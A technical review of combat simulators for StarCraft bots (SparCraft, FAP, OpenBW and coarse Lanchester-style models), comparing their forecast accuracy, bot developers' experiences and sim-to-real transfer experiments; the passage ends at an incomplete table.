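Erickson and Buro (2014), in *Global State Evaluation in StarCraft*, used the difference between real and simulated fights to measure players' skill. They took fights from 391 games between human Protoss players and ran each one in SparCraft, with both armies following the same script. If a player came out of the real fight in better shape than the script did in the simulated one, Erickson and Buro counted that as evidence of skill at controlling units.

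The two studies therefore attribute the same difference to different causes, one to simulator error and the other to player skill, and a replay can't show which is correct. If an army wins in SparCraft only because its units walk through one another, a player who loses the real fight with that army gets a low mark for failing to do something impossible. The paired experiments found large errors in fights without human players, so the players can't account for the whole gap between SparCraft and the game.

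The explanation also has to account for why the coarse models did well even though they leave out the players' control. Perhaps ignoring movement gives better predictions than assuming the wrong movement. SparCraft's kiting scripts, which move units the most, predicted fewer winners correctly than its other scripts. This is consistent with the idea but doesn't prove it.

Removing the players from the real fights as well would help separate the two causes. Helmke, Kreymer and Wiegand (2012) did this in the game's sequel in *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2*. They set up 12 match-ups between mixed armies, ordered both sides to advance and attack, and gave no further commands. They ran each match-up ten times in the real engine and compared the results with four coarse models, each adding a rule to the one before.

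In one match-up, a Terran army of marines and other ranged units beat a Protoss army in all ten fights. The simplest model gave the Terran side a 17% chance of winning. The estimate rose to 62% when ranged units got a free first round of shots, to 89% when the model included bonus damage against certain unit types, and to 94% when melee units died first. But in a larger match-up against a Zerg army, the Terran side won nine of ten fights, and none of the models put its chance above 19%.

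Helmke and colleagues think the models overrate Zerglings, small melee units that fight in swarms. The models let every Zergling attack at once, but in the game ranged units bunch together and only so many Zerglings fit around them. Leaving out collisions can therefore make a coarse model's predictions wrong, as it can SparCraft's, even when nobody is controlling the units. Uriarte and Ontañón's models also leave out collisions, so their high scores may not carry over to fights where many melee units attack a tight group.

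### Predictors trained on a simulator

Researchers can avoid the noise of human play by training a predictor on simulated fights, but the predictor then learns the simulator's errors too. In *Predicting Army Combat Outcomes in StarCraft*, Stanescu, Poo Hernandez and colleagues (2013) trained a statistical model on fights between Marines, Firebats, Zealots and Dragoons. They generated all the training and test fights in SparCraft, partly to get as many as they wanted and partly to exclude differences in player skill. After training on 500 fights, the model correctly predicted the winner about 91% of the time when large armies started in lines.

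Since SparCraft has no collisions, they also simulated fights that could not take place in StarCraft, with each army's units all starting on a single point. In these fights, accuracy for large armies fell to 85%. They suggest this is because stacked ranged units can all fire together and kill approaching enemies almost instantly, an advantage their model could not represent.

They also used the model to choose an army that would beat a given opponent. With no limit on its size, the chosen army won 98% of the time against the larger opponents, but this test was also run in SparCraft. An army that wins there only because its units overlap would count as correct, and a program that searches for winning armies has a good chance of finding one.

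The Lanchester predictor that Stanescu and colleagues published in 2015 reached 93.2% accuracy on SparCraft fights with seven types of unit. This figure measures agreement with SparCraft, so it leaves the predictor's accuracy in real fights uncertain. If SparCraft predicts the right winner in 88% of real fights, a predictor that agrees with it 93.2% of the time could be right in about 81% to 95% of them, depending on whether they disagree when SparCraft is right or when it is wrong. This range is only a rough guide, since the two percentages come from different sets of fights.

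### From predicting fights to winning games

Uriarte and Ontañón tested the coarse models in play by building them into their StarCraft bot, Nova. The bot used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves from many sampled playouts. To keep the number of moves manageable, they divided the map into regions and grouped units of the same type within each region. Each group could move to a neighbouring region, attack or wait. When opposing groups met during the search, the combat model determined the outcome.

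The search ran 10,000 playouts every 400 frames, or about every 17 seconds. Uriarte and Ontañón paused the game during each search and turned off the fog of war, so they could not enter the bot in matches against other bots. Each version played 100 games against StarCraft's built-in AI on one map, with a limit of 20 minutes per game.

| Control of the army | Won | Lost | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
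| Hand-written rules | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Search, falling damage | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Search, Lanchester | 68 | 1 | 31 |
| Search, constant damage | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Random orders | 3 | 3 | 94 |

The Lanchester model predicted the replay fights best, but the falling-damage model won more games. This looks like the objective mismatch found in learned models, where better prediction does not always give better plans, but the evidence is weak. Each model played 100 games, so the 7-win difference between them could easily be chance, and their accuracy on the replays differed by less than a percentage point. The 15-win difference between falling and constant damage is more convincing. These two models predicted the winner about equally well in the replays. Planning also depends on how many units will survive and when they will be free for the next fight, and constant damage distorts both, as the seven-unit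 example shows.

The number of wins also depended on things that have little to do with combat. In the games it failed to finish, the constant-damage version was ahead but could not find the last enemy units. With the same combat model, the bot won 60 games when its map included every building, 25 when it included only the main bases, and 2 when it included only the bases and treated narrow passages as separate regions. These changes to the map affected the results far more than the choice of combat model did.

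The hand-written rules beat every version of the search and took about four minutes less per win, without pausing the game. Uriarte and Ontañón did not test SparCraft in Nova, so the experiment can't show whether its lower accuracy on replays would have led to worse play.

UAlbertaBot uses SparCraft simulations to decide whether to attack. Stanescu and colleagues replaced these simulations with a coarse model, their Lanchester predictor, and played 200 games against each of six competition bots, including the original UAlbertaBot.

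| Basis for attacking or retreating | Average games won | Won against MooseBot |
|---|---|---|
| SparCraft simulation | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Lanchester, unit strengths from statistics | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Lanchester, unit strengths learned from real fights | 69.7% | 93.0% |

With strengths taken from the game's statistics, the gain of 3 percentage points over SparCraft is small enough to be chance. Learning the strengths helped more. Stanescu and colleagues learned them for each opponent from 500 fights recorded in earlier matches, so the values came from the game itself and reflected how well that bot controlled its units. About 70% of the improvement from learning came from one opponent, MooseBot, and the average gain against the other five bots was only 2 points. The bot using these forecasts builds only Zealots, so a better forecast often just makes it wait for one more before attacking.

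Uriarte and Ontañón found that learned rates made predictions worse, whereas here learned strengths made play better. The two results are compatible because rates learned from hundreds of players describe an average player, while strengths learned from one bot describe the opponent that UAlbertaBot is about to fight. Soemers (2014), in *Tactical Planning Using MCTS in the Game of StarCraft*, also reports that his bot did better in real games on a ladder of competing bots when its search used Lanchester's square law instead of a simpler linear combat model.

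### Fights that people chose to take

A good score on replays is weaker evidence for a planner than it seems, because players decide which fights to take. Players who expect to lose often retreat, and if they escape, the fight is left out of the test because neither army was destroyed. Many of the remaining fights were probably one-sided from the start. Uriarte and Ontañón also tried a formula that multiplies each unit's damage rate by the square root of its hit points and compares the two armies' totals. It correctly predicted the winner in 93.22% of the fights that SparCraft supports, without any simulation.

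The square law shows that close fights would reveal more about the models' errors, but Uriarte and Ontañón grouped their results by the number of unit types in each army, not by how evenly matched the armies were. A model could be right in 94% of all the fights and still do little better than guessing in the close ones.

Accuracy on replays also overstates how far a bot can trust a recommendation to attack. Every recorded fight has one winner and one loser, so an army chosen at random from the data wins half the time. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts 90% of wins and 90% of losses. If a bot with a weak army considers 100 attacks and only 10 would succeed, the simulator recommends 9 of those 10, but also 9 of the 90 that would fail, so half of the attacks it recommends are mistakes.

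A simulator can predict most human fights correctly and still be wrong about the plans a search selects, because a search looks for unusual ways of fighting as well as favourable fights. Uriarte and Ontañón ran SparCraft with fixed scripts and without search. Human players know that marines block one another and rarely order a whole line to retreat through itself, so replays contain few fights that would expose the simulator's error of letting marines pass through one another. Portfolio Greedy Search chose plans of this sort in the crowded marine fight, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.22.

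## Observations from tournament bots

Uriarte and Ontañón needed only one forecast for each recorded fight. A tournament bot runs a new simulation every few frames and acts on each result, so a wrong forecast affects which fights it gets into next.

Most full-game bots use their simulator for a simpler task than Portfolio Greedy Search does. The simulator only predicts whether a group of units would win if it fought now, and the bot attacks or retreats accordingly. Separate rules control the individual units.

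The fullest public record of how this works in practice comes from Jay Scott, who writes the bot Steamhammer and a blog about its failures. Steamhammer grew out of UAlbertaBot and kept its use of SparCraft. It sorts its army into clusters of nearby units and simulates a fight between each cluster and the enemies around it. According to Scott's *Steamhammer 2.1 change list*, the bot then adds up the cost of each side's surviving units and counts the side with the higher total as the winner. Scott admits that this seems illogical, but it did better in his tests than alternatives such as choosing the side that lost less.

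The choice of rule can reverse the decision. Suppose an army worth 1,000 attacks one worth 400, and in the simulation it loses 300 and destroys 200. Comparing survivors favors attacking, 700 to 200, but comparing losses favors staying away, because the attacker loses more than it destroys.

Scott's rule also misjudged some fights. Zerglings cannot hit aircraft, and Corsairs, a Protoss fighter, cannot hit anything on the ground, so a simulated fight between them kills nobody. But ten zerglings cost 250 and two Corsairs cost 500, so the rule counted the fight as a loss for the zerglings, and they might run from aircraft that could not hurt them. Scott now leaves such aircraft out of the simulation and counts any fight without losses of his own as a win.

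### From one forecast to a lost army

If a simulator consistently overrates an attack, running it again does not correct the error. When it wrongly predicts that a single unit will beat a defensive building, the bot sends each new unit to attack as soon as it appears. The units die one after another, although six together might have destroyed the building.

Occasional errors also add up. Suppose an army waits outside a base it cannot take, the bot simulates the attack once a second, and each forecast has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. Within a minute, the chance of at least one mistaken order to attack is about 70%. The bot will probably order a retreat after the next forecast, but by then the army may have come under fire.

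Steamhammer often switched back and forth between attacking and retreating. Tully Elliston, who follows the bot's games, complained under Scott's change list that its zerglings lost winnable fights by running in and out while the enemy marines stood still and fired. Scott names two causes. The bot keeps changing which enemies it includes in the simulation, so the forecast can change even when the armies have not. Retreating units also lose sight of some of the enemies chasing them. Another reader, MarcoDBAA, suggested that losing sight of enemies could cause a loop in which the bot assumes they have stayed behind, attacks the few it can still see, meets the whole army and retreats again.

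More accurate physics would not fix this, because the simulation predicts the outcome if the zerglings fight, but not the losses they would take retreating from marines at close range.

Too much caution causes a different problem. Scott reports in *experience with the updated SparCraft version* that his mutalisks (flying Zerg units) attacked less readily when he tried a newer SparCraft. The first few saw a bunker, a fortified shelter for infantry, and pulled back to wait for reinforcements. The reinforcements stayed at home because the forecast was bad, so each group waited for the other, although together they might have been strong enough.

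### Two versions of SparCraft in the same bot

In *a few SparCraft test results*, Scott compared the newer SparCraft with the old one by having two copies of Steamhammer play each other. The copies differed only in the simulator and used the same opening. With an opening that leads to early mutalisks, the copy with the newer SparCraft won 11 games to 4. It also won 2 to 1 each with zerglings and hydralisks (Zerg units that shoot) and with Dragoons. Games with masses of zerglings ended in stalemates that took too long to finish.

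Scott considers only the first result meaningful, and even that one is not conclusive, because if the two versions were equally good, one or the other would still win at least 11 of 15 games about 12% of the time. His other evidence is that he watched the newer version come from behind to win some of the games. He warns that the test design exaggerates the difference, since bots playing different openings would rarely depend so heavily on fights between mutalisks.

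The improvement did not extend to mutalisks attacking spore colonies, Zerg buildings that shoot at aircraft. Scott at first thought the newer version handled these buildings better, but in the test games the mutalisks flew to their deaths as before. Scott reports in *more findings on the new SparCraft version* that the simulator predicted a win for a single mutalisk against a spore colony. Yet it had correctly predicted a narrow win for a few marines attacking a sunken colony, the equivalent building against ground units. Scott took the contrast as a sign of a bug.

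The paired experiments of 2017 could not have revealed this error because their only flying units were Wraiths fighting other Wraiths. Someone who relied on those fights might have concluded that SparCraft was safe to use for all aircraft. The four fights also included no buildings, healers or units that attack by blowing themselves up, and Scott had problems with all three.

Scott at first worked around the bug instead of repairing it. Steamhammer left enemy spore colonies out of the simulation and removed six of its own mutalisks for each one, or fewer if the building was damaged (three at half its hit points). Six mutalisks are about enough to beat a spore colony safely, but Scott concedes that removing six is too many, especially when the colonies stand apart and the mutalisks can attack them one at a time. The workaround also weakens the simulated mutalisks against everything else. If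 twelve of them face two spore colonies and a few hydralisks, the simulation has no mutalisks left to fight the hydralisks.

Such a correction has to be maintained. By version 2.1, Steamhammer had a different simulator, and its mutalisks were again dying at spore colonies. Scott supposed the workaround had broken. A reader named Bruce pointed to a bug in how the new simulator handled flying units, which might also explain the losses.

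Scott and his readers found several other substitutions and errors:

- Steamhammer's code replaced every medic, a unit that heals infantry and cannot shoot, with a marine. This gives the enemy extra firepower and removes the healing. Another bot author, Arrak, reported that zerglings and hydralisks badly underestimated marines with medics, and a third suspected the substitution. The newer SparCraft rejected medics altogether.
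- SparCraft's function for checking whether it supports a unit type returned "true" for scourge, flyers that destroy themselves on impact. With scourge in the fight, the simulation stopped with an error. Scott changed the function to return "false".
- Neither version could simulate bunkers, so the bot put about five marines in place of each. Arrak represented bunkers and anti-aircraft buildings as photon cannons, which shoot at both air and ground. His mutalisks did slightly better, but his hydralisks became too afraid of Terran bases.

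The newer version also failed with errors fairly often in other situations. Scott made Steamhammer treat every failure as a predicted defeat, so the units retreated, which usually changed the situation enough for the next simulation to run. But an army could then retreat because of a programming error as well as because of a strong enemy. Until Scott corrected it, the false report about scourge would have caused a retreat in every fight that included them.

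Running time was the deciding problem. Most simulations took microseconds, but some took tens of milliseconds, and small changes in the input could make the difference between the two. Scott often saw spikes in the newer version that were four times as high as in the old one. Such spikes can lose games even for a bot that averages well under the 42 milliseconds AIIDE allows per frame, and they are most likely in large battles late in the game.

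### FAP

Scott dropped SparCraft in Steamhammer 1.3 because it occasionally broke the time limit in long games. He replaced it with FAP (Fast APproximation), a small simulator that Hannes Bredberg wrote for his own bot, Neohuman.

In every frame of a fight simulated by FAP, each unit attacks the closest enemy if it can and otherwise moves toward it. FAP has no other scripts and no search. Jabbo16's *JFAP*, a Java translation of FAP, shows the usual procedure. The bot adds the units on both sides, records each side's score, runs the fight for a set number of frames (96 by default, or four seconds), and compares the scores again. If the fight would take longer, the simulation stops before either side has won, so the bot has to judge it by the losses so far.

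Scott reports in *a first look at the FastAPproximation combat simulator* that FAP ignored the map entirely, while SparCraft kept ground units on walkable terrain. Both let units overlap and ignored the advantage of high ground. FAP also lacked splash damage (damage to units near the target), suicide units and nearly all spells, but it supported bunkers and medics, as well as reavers and carriers, two powerful Protoss units that SparCraft left out. Bredberg read the review and began adding suicide units and elevation.

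FAP also modeled bunkers incorrectly. It assumed that each bunker held four marines and removed them when the bunker was destroyed. In the game, they climb out and keep shooting. Scott could find this by reading the code, because FAP is short. He considered its small size a major advantage over SparCraft, which is large and hard to modify.

In *Steamhammer 1.3 release version*, Scott reports no practical disadvantage from switching from SparCraft to FAP, which was faster, less buggy and seemed slightly more accurate even for plain zerglings against Zealots. Another bot author, MicroDK, found FAP at least twice as fast with small armies and saw no difference in his bot's behaviour. SparCraft's main strength, searching for good moves, was of little use to bots that needed only a forecast. The simpler program forecast at least as well, as the coarse models did in the replay tests.

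Playing games with FAP did not expose all its errors. In a comment under Scott's release notes, Bredberg reported a bug in concussive damage, which Vultures and a few other Terran units deal. In StarCraft, these weapons do 100% of their damage to small units, 50% to medium ones and 25% to large ones, but FAP had used 100%, 75% and 50%. Bredberg did not think the bug mattered much, and it made no difference for zerglings, which are small. But simulated Vultures did twice the correct damage to large units such as tanks. Under Lanchester's square law, doubling one side's kill rate lets it beat an army √2 times as large, so a bot with Vultures could expect to beat about 41% more tanks than it really could. A Zerg bot would overestimate the danger that enemy Vultures posed to its hydralisks.

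Scott had not noticed any of this. A factor-of-two error can go unnoticed in ordinary games if it affects only some pairs of units and the bot's other mistakes hide it.

### Margins, delays and second opinions

Later simulators filled some of FAP's gaps but kept its basic approach. Bytekeeper's *ASS*, a Java library descended from FAP, adds splash damage, kiting, repair and the effect of high ground. It can also simulate some or all units running away, so a bot could estimate the losses from a retreat before ordering one. However, it still lets units reach full speed instantly and does not update their elevation or visibility during the fight. The bot CherryPi has its own simulator, which ignores collisions, turning, acceleration and attack animations, according to TorchCraftAI's *cherrypi::CombatSim Class Reference*.

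Because these forecasts are rough, programmers change how their bots use them. Steamhammer's oldest remedy, inherited from UAlbertaBot, was a timer that kept units retreating until it ran out. This reduced switching between attack and retreat, but the bot also missed easy kills, such as an enemy worker that came out to scout.

Dan Gant, who wrote PurpleWave, a bot that mainly plays Protoss, explains in *PurpleWave Survey* that his simulator ignores terrain and collisions to save time. He adjusts the simulator's results by hand, for example to discourage attacks into narrow passages. He also applies hysteresis, which means that the bot needs stronger evidence to reverse a decision than to keep to it. A bot might start an attack when its forecast rises above 0.6 but call it off only below 0.4, so small changes around 0.5 don't change its decision.

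Gant varies this gap according to how much harm changing course would do. Dragoons can easily get away from marines, so PurpleWave lets them switch between fighting and retreating on weak evidence. Zealots that charge siege tanks take heavy fire on the way in and again on the way out, so they should either commit or stay away. Individual units may also act against the group's decision. A cheap unit about to kill an expensive one can keep fighting, and a Dragoon can kite slow Zealots even when the forecast for the whole fight is bad.

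Christian McCrave, who wrote the bot McRave, replaced the simulation with an estimate of strength. Scott's *MCRS and TorchCraftAI* describes his library, then called MCRS and now Horizon. The library compares damage, hit points and armour, allows for high ground and the time each unit needs to get within range, and returns separate values for air and ground units. McCrave wanted to avoid wasting units on an attack just because a single number was favourable.

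Corrections learned from past fights seem to be rarer. PurpleWave learns from earlier games, but Gant describes it as learning which strategy to play, not how far to trust its simulator. The clearest example is the unit strengths that Stanescu and colleagues learned for each opponent, though bunkers limited these too. A bot cannot see how many marines are inside a bunker, so the team gave bunkers five possible strengths, from empty to full, and inferred the number of marines from the damage their Zealots took. The model also left out bunker repairs, which IceBot made. In 200 games per version against IceBot, the team won 19.5% with SparCraft and 23.5% with learned strengths, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

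### What rankings reveal about a simulator

Some of the strongest competition bots use simulators of this kind. bmnielsen's *Stardust* runs a modified version of FAP. In Scott's tables in *AIIDE 2023*, Stardust won 83% of its games and came second, about one percentage point behind the winner, BananaBrain. PurpleWave won 58% and Steamhammer about 50%. A bot can therefore play well compared with other bots even if its simulator leaves out much of the game.

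The ranking is weak evidence of which simulator is best, because the bots also differ in their openings, economies and control of individual units. Stardust and Steamhammer both adopted FAP, yet they finished 33 points apart. A fair test would swap simulators within one bot, as Scott did, but with many more games. He would need about 780 games to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in win rate from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. When a reader suggested comparing FAP and SparCraft this way, Scott agreed that it was a good idea but said it would take a huge number of games.

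Scott's notes are more useful for finding errors than for measuring how common they are. A mutalisk attacking a spore colony alone is recognisable as a mistake from a single case, but one has to check the forecast to tell whether the simulator or another part of the bot caused it. Scott wrote about the failures he happened to notice in his own bot, so his notes are no guide to how often such errors occur elsewhere.

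Scott is still working on the same decisions. He entered Steamhammer 6.2.4 in the 2026 AIIDE competition, and his *Steamhammer* page lists fixes to cases where the bot bypasses its combat simulation, along with air units that are "less bad about retreating". A new controller for mutalisks was not ready in time. When it plays a random race, this version has a lower rating than the previous release on BASIL, a ladder where bots play each other continuously. Scott believes that the bot plays better than before but that its opponents have improved faster, probably with the help of AI coding tools.

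## Rebuilding the game engine exactly

Scott and other bot authors correct their simulators one error at a time, often after a bad forecast has lost them an army. A more direct remedy is to build a new engine that behaves exactly like the original but that anyone can copy, modify and run without graphics. In 2016, Usunier and colleagues wrote that they could not use tree search directly because they had no StarCraft simulator, and that writing one "would be a daunting task". A few months later, a programmer known as tscmoo, who had been writing a StarCraft bot, released the first version of such an engine, OpenBW.

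### OpenBW

tscmoo started the project because the original game is hard to run automatically in large numbers. It needs Windows, and a game between two bots takes two synchronized copies of StarCraft, each with its own copy of BWAPI, as TorchCraftAI's *System Architecture* explains.

tscmoo worked from a disassembly, a listing of the machine instructions in the original program, and so could read rules that Churchill and Buro had to infer from watching the game. OpenBW reproduces everything that decides the course of a game, including movement, path-finding and attacks. From the original it needs only three data files, which hold unit statistics, images and sounds. The first release ran only games between two Terran players. Zerg units followed within two weeks and Protoss in January 2017, and the source code came out that June.

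Bots connect to the engine through a modified BWAPI. According to *BWAPI for OpenBW*, this version replaces StarCraft with OpenBW, can turn off the display, and no longer works with the original game. Its developers expected the official BWAPI to adopt OpenBW eventually, but BWAPI's instructions for version 5 still list OpenBW as unsupported.

### Replays as a test

A replay stores only commands, so rerunning one is a strict test of a new engine. In the forum thread *OpenBW introduction*, the project's organisers propose running the same replay in the original and new engines at once and comparing the game states. Schneider and Buro made a similar comparison for one duel in SparCraft, but a replay covers a whole game.

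Even a small difference between the engines can make a replay diverge from the original game. In StarCraft, a bug sometimes gets units stuck on a ramp. If a new engine lacks the bug, a unit that got stuck in the original game reaches the top and starts shooting. The player's next recorded commands, which may have been meant to free the unit, now go to one that is already fighting, and the two games diverge further. OpenBW therefore has to copy the original engine's bugs as well as its rules.

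The rebuilt engine also has to copy the original's random draws. Computer games usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. If the new engine makes one extra draw when a marine fires, every later draw shifts by one place, and shots that hit in the original may miss.

Passing the test would show that the engines agree on every rule the recorded game used. It would be stronger evidence than SparCraft's correct prediction of 88% of winners, because two engines can agree on the winner while disagreeing about almost everything else. Comparing states frame by frame also identifies the first frame on which the engines differ, which helps a programmer find the faulty rule.

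The test may be stricter than a planner needs. One early user saw a replay run correctly for at least ten minutes, or about 14,000 frames, before it diverged from the original game. That replay failed the test, but a combat playout covers only a few seconds, so an error that appeared so late would hardly affect a bot.

But a replay can't test rules that nobody used in that game. A contributor to the thread asked about a bug that once let a player reverse the infestation of a command centre, and was told that the developers might miss something so rare. If 1,000 randomly chosen replays all stayed in step, one could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of similar games would fail. The organisers said they could use roughly 250,000 replays, which would lower the limit to about one game in 83,000 if they all stayed in step. Both limits apply only to games like the recorded ones, and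 a search may give combinations of orders that no human would try. Replays also bypass the modified BWAPI, so the engine could be perfect while the interface reported a unit's status a frame late.

In January 2017 the organisers wanted an automated replay test but did not have one running. They appear to have published no agreement rate since. The claim that OpenBW is exact therefore rests on its method and on users' reports of errors, without a measured score like those for SparCraft.

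### Large numbers of games

Research groups have used OpenBW mainly to run many games outside competitions. The best-documented case is TorchCraftAI, the platform behind the bot CherryPi. Facebook AI Research announced the platform as open source in *Hello, Github!* (2018), and TorchCraftAI's *Installation (Linux)* includes OpenBW among the programs to build. *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (2018) packages the original game to run on several operating systems and lists OpenBW support as a plan.

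Training a bot can take millions of games. In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018) used 2.8 million recorded games to train CherryPi to switch strategies during a game. If each lasted ten minutes, playing them one after another at normal speed would take about 53 years. The researchers do not name their engine, so this example illustrates the need for a fast engine but does not show that they used OpenBW.

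In *Growing Action Spaces* (2019), a network learned to control groups of nearby units in battles with 50 to 100 units a side. It learned to form a wall or a curve around the enemy so that as many units as possible could fire at once. The paper uses TorchCraftAI's description of units and maps but does not specify which engine ran the fights. Formations matter in both the original engine and OpenBW because units take up space in both. A program trained in SparCraft would gain much less from learning to spread out.

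### Exact arithmetic without the source code

An exact engine also has to round numbers as the original does. The programmer walnut356 encountered this problem while building a combat simulator for StarCraft II, the game's sequel. Most values in that game's editor are fixed-point numbers, stored as whole multiples of 1/4096. Ordinary floating-point numbers are more precise, so a simulator that uses them gets slightly different results.

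walnut356's example is the time between attacks for an upgraded zergling. The editor gives 0.696, which the simulator divides by 1.2 for the upgrade and by 1.4 for the game speed. In floating point, the result is 0.41429. In fixed point, the three numbers become 2851, 4915 and 5734, all in 4096ths. The first division gives 2375.9, which the simulator cuts to 2375. The second gives 1696.5, which it cuts to 1696, and 1696/4096 is 0.41406. If the program divides in floating point and converts only at the end, it gets 1697/4096, or 0.41431. Rounding each division to the nearest 4096th would also give 0.41431, and walnut356 does not know whether the game rounds or cuts.

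The first two results differ by about 0.05%. After 100 attacks, the difference adds up to about 0.02 seconds, which would rarely change a bot's decision. But it could move an attack to a different step of the game, which is unacceptable in an engine that has to keep a replay in sync.

Without the source code, walnut356 also had to guess or leave open several other rules:

- **Game speed.** The closest fixed-point value to 1.4 is about 1.3999, and the engine may use either. A cheat code accepts a speed of 524,287, the largest whole number the format can hold, and ignores 524,288. This suggests that the speed is a fixed-point number too, but doesn't prove it.
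- **Order of events.** Suppose a zergling with one hit point regenerates a tiny amount and takes one point of damage in the same step. If healing comes first, it survives. If damage comes first, it may die.
- **Random delays.** A zealot strikes twice per attack, and the random delay before an attack may or may not apply to the second blow.
- **Path-finding and random numbers.** walnut356 does not know exactly how the game finds paths or which formula produces its random draws.

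The project's first instalment covers only three unit types, and units choose their targets at random. It has no positions, path-finding or collisions, and careful arithmetic does little to make up for the missing collisions. walnut356 tested it on ten stalkers against twelve roaches, both ranged units. The roaches won 878 of 1,000 simulated fights and 17 of 20 in the game. These rates are close, but 17 wins in 20 fights is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. walnut356 also pushed the armies together before each real fight to reduce the effect of positioning. The test therefore avoided the kind of fight in which SparCraft did worst.

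### Too slow for a search

A simulator that copies every rule also has to do all the computation the original engine does. Portfolio Greedy Search needs 34 playouts for 15 units and two scripts. If each playout covers seven seconds, the average length of a fight in the replay tests, the search has to simulate about 5,700 frames in 40 milliseconds.

For comparison, *StarCraft II* (2017) reports how fast the sequel's real engine runs on a single thread, and *ELF* (2017) describes Mini-RTS, a small strategy game that researchers wrote for fast training.

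| Program | Frames a second | Frames in 40 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft under BWAPI | up to 800 | 32 |
| StarCraft II, full-size map | 200–700 | 8–28 |
| StarCraft II, small map without combat | 1,600–2,000 | 64–80 |
| Mini-RTS, one processor core | 40,000 | 1,600 |
| Needed for 34 playouts | 143,000 | 5,700 |

The StarCraft II figures include the time to draw the program's view of the game, which is most of the time on the small map, so the engine alone would be faster there. But even Mini-RTS, with far simpler rules, would complete only nine or ten such playouts. OpenBW's developers appear to have published no speed measurements. Their replay viewer has a setting of 1,024 times normal speed, or about 24,000 frames a second, though a computer may not keep up. At that rate, 40 milliseconds would allow about six playouts. walnut356's simulator, which leaves out positions, could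 run about 800 of its fights in the same time.

### The information an exact engine lacks

Even if a future computer could run an exact engine fast enough, a bot in a match would still have to supply the current state of the game, and BWAPI hides enemy units in the fog of war. An exact engine that starts from the wrong state predicts the wrong future. Small errors in the starting state can grow into large ones, and this same sensitivity makes replays a strict test of an engine.

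Gehring and colleagues tried to fill in the hidden part by using the true number of enemy units to train their network to estimate that number from what CherryPi could see. The estimates followed the true numbers closely in two games against unfamiliar bots, but they added little to CherryPi's play. Learning when to switch strategies raised its win rate against the training opponents from 79% to about 88%, and adding the estimates raised it by at most another 0.2 percentage points, which was within the variation between runs. The enemy's plans are even harder to supply, because no engine contains the other bot's code.

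Random draws remain unpredictable as well, since OpenBW can use the original's formula but a bot in a match does not know the seed.

The exact engine can still be useful in a match despite these gaps. Even with the wrong seed and a few enemies missing, it would predict that 15 marines cannot retreat through their own ranks.

A patch to the game can reopen the gap. According to TorchCraftAI's instructions, OpenBW needs data files from StarCraft version 1.16.1 and does not work with files from later versions. Brood War bots avoid the problem because BWAPI still runs on 1.16.1. If a game updates itself online, researchers can't always keep it on one version, and would then have to repeat the replay tests after every patch.

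### Choosing between exact and coarse

Rebuilding an engine takes the least work when the game has few rules. The rules of Generals.io, a strategy game on a grid, take about a minute to learn, according to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, which also reports making its simulator 10,000 times faster. A commercial game with dozens of unit types and undocumented bugs takes far more work. According to SFTtech, which develops *openage*, an open rebuild of the Age of Empires engine, a fully authentic feel "can only be approximated".

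Rebuilding the engine exactly is probably not worth the effort for a bot that only has to decide whether to attack, because coarse models already forecast most fights correctly and are fast to run and easy to tune. An exact engine is more useful for training, which has no real-time limit, and for checking a search's plans in crowded fights.

A bot could also combine the two by searching in a coarse simulator and running only the best two plans in the exact engine. Two seven-second playouts take 336 frames, so the exact engine would have to run at 8,400 frames a second to finish them in 40 milliseconds. That is about a seventeenth of the speed that the full search requires. This check would catch a plan that wins only because the coarse simulator lets marines overlap, but the bot would still miss any good plan that the coarse simulator had rejected.

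Outside matches, researchers could also use the exact engine to help correct the coarse one. With OpenBW's source code, they could turn off collisions, leave every other rule unchanged, and rerun the fight of 15 marines against 16 to see how many of the losses collisions caused.

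## Transfer experiments: policies trained in a substitute and run in the real game

A bot that searches during a match has about 40 milliseconds for its simulations. Programmers can avoid this limit by doing all the simulation before the match. They train a policy over many games in the substitute and then run the finished policy in the real game, a step known as transfer. The policy still reacts to every new game state, but it needs little computing time because it no longer simulates anything.

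If someone adds collisions to SparCraft, the next search will take them into account, but a policy trained without collisions will keep making the same bad moves until it is trained again. The policy can also continue training in the real game, where moves that worked only in the simulator start to lose. A search will repeat the simulator's errors until someone changes the simulator.

### A whole match in 923 lines

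Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of transfer on full games of StarCraft II in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning*. They wrote a drastically simplified version of the game, called a Thought-Game. It covers the whole match in rough outline, whereas SparCraft simulates only combat but tracks each unit.

The researchers divided the game's rules into nine modules and ranked them by importance. Combat came first, followed by the cost of units and buildings, the population limit, the technology tree (which buildings a player needs before making others), production times, production queues, and two modules for mining. They left out the last module, which determines where buildings can stand.

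The map is a straight line of five squares between the two bases, and each step represents nine seconds of the real game. An attacking army advances one square per step. When two armies meet, the model totals the damage each side deals and subtracts it from the other, starting with melee units. Soldiers have no positions within a square, so they cannot collide or kite. The opponent, also simplified, has five buildings, receives soldiers on a fixed schedule and attacks once it has more than 50.

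A policy from this model can play the real game only if something translates between the two. In general, that takes one function f_s that turns a real state s into a model state and another, f_a, that turns the chosen action back into a real one:

a = f_a(π(f_s(s))),

where π is the policy. Liu and colleagues kept the translation simple by using matching descriptions on both sides. A state in either program is a list of numbers, such as the minerals in stock and the count of each type of unit and building. The policy chooses among ten macro-actions, each of which stands for a short series of commands. To build a zealot in the real game, for example, the bot selects a gateway and orders the unit. "Attack" sends the whole army to the enemy base.

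The policy makes one such choice every two seconds and never controls individual soldiers. This is probably why it could be trained without collisions. In the real game, the engine moves the units around one another, and the policy only chooses when to send them.

### Before and after further training

In the Thought-Game, the opponent became stronger each time the policy's win rate reached 95%. After the hardest level, Liu and colleagues moved the policy to the real game, where it faced the level-7 built-in AI, the strongest that does not cheat. It won about half its games at first and nearly all after further training. The initial drop in win rate reflects both the simplified rules and the change of opponent, and the experiment does not separate their effects. During the further training, the policy learned to attack as soon as it had its first soldier instead of gathering an army at home.

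The table compares the results with an earlier method by Pang and colleagues, who trained only in the real game, on similar hardware. At levels 8 to 10, the AI cheats.

| | Pang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
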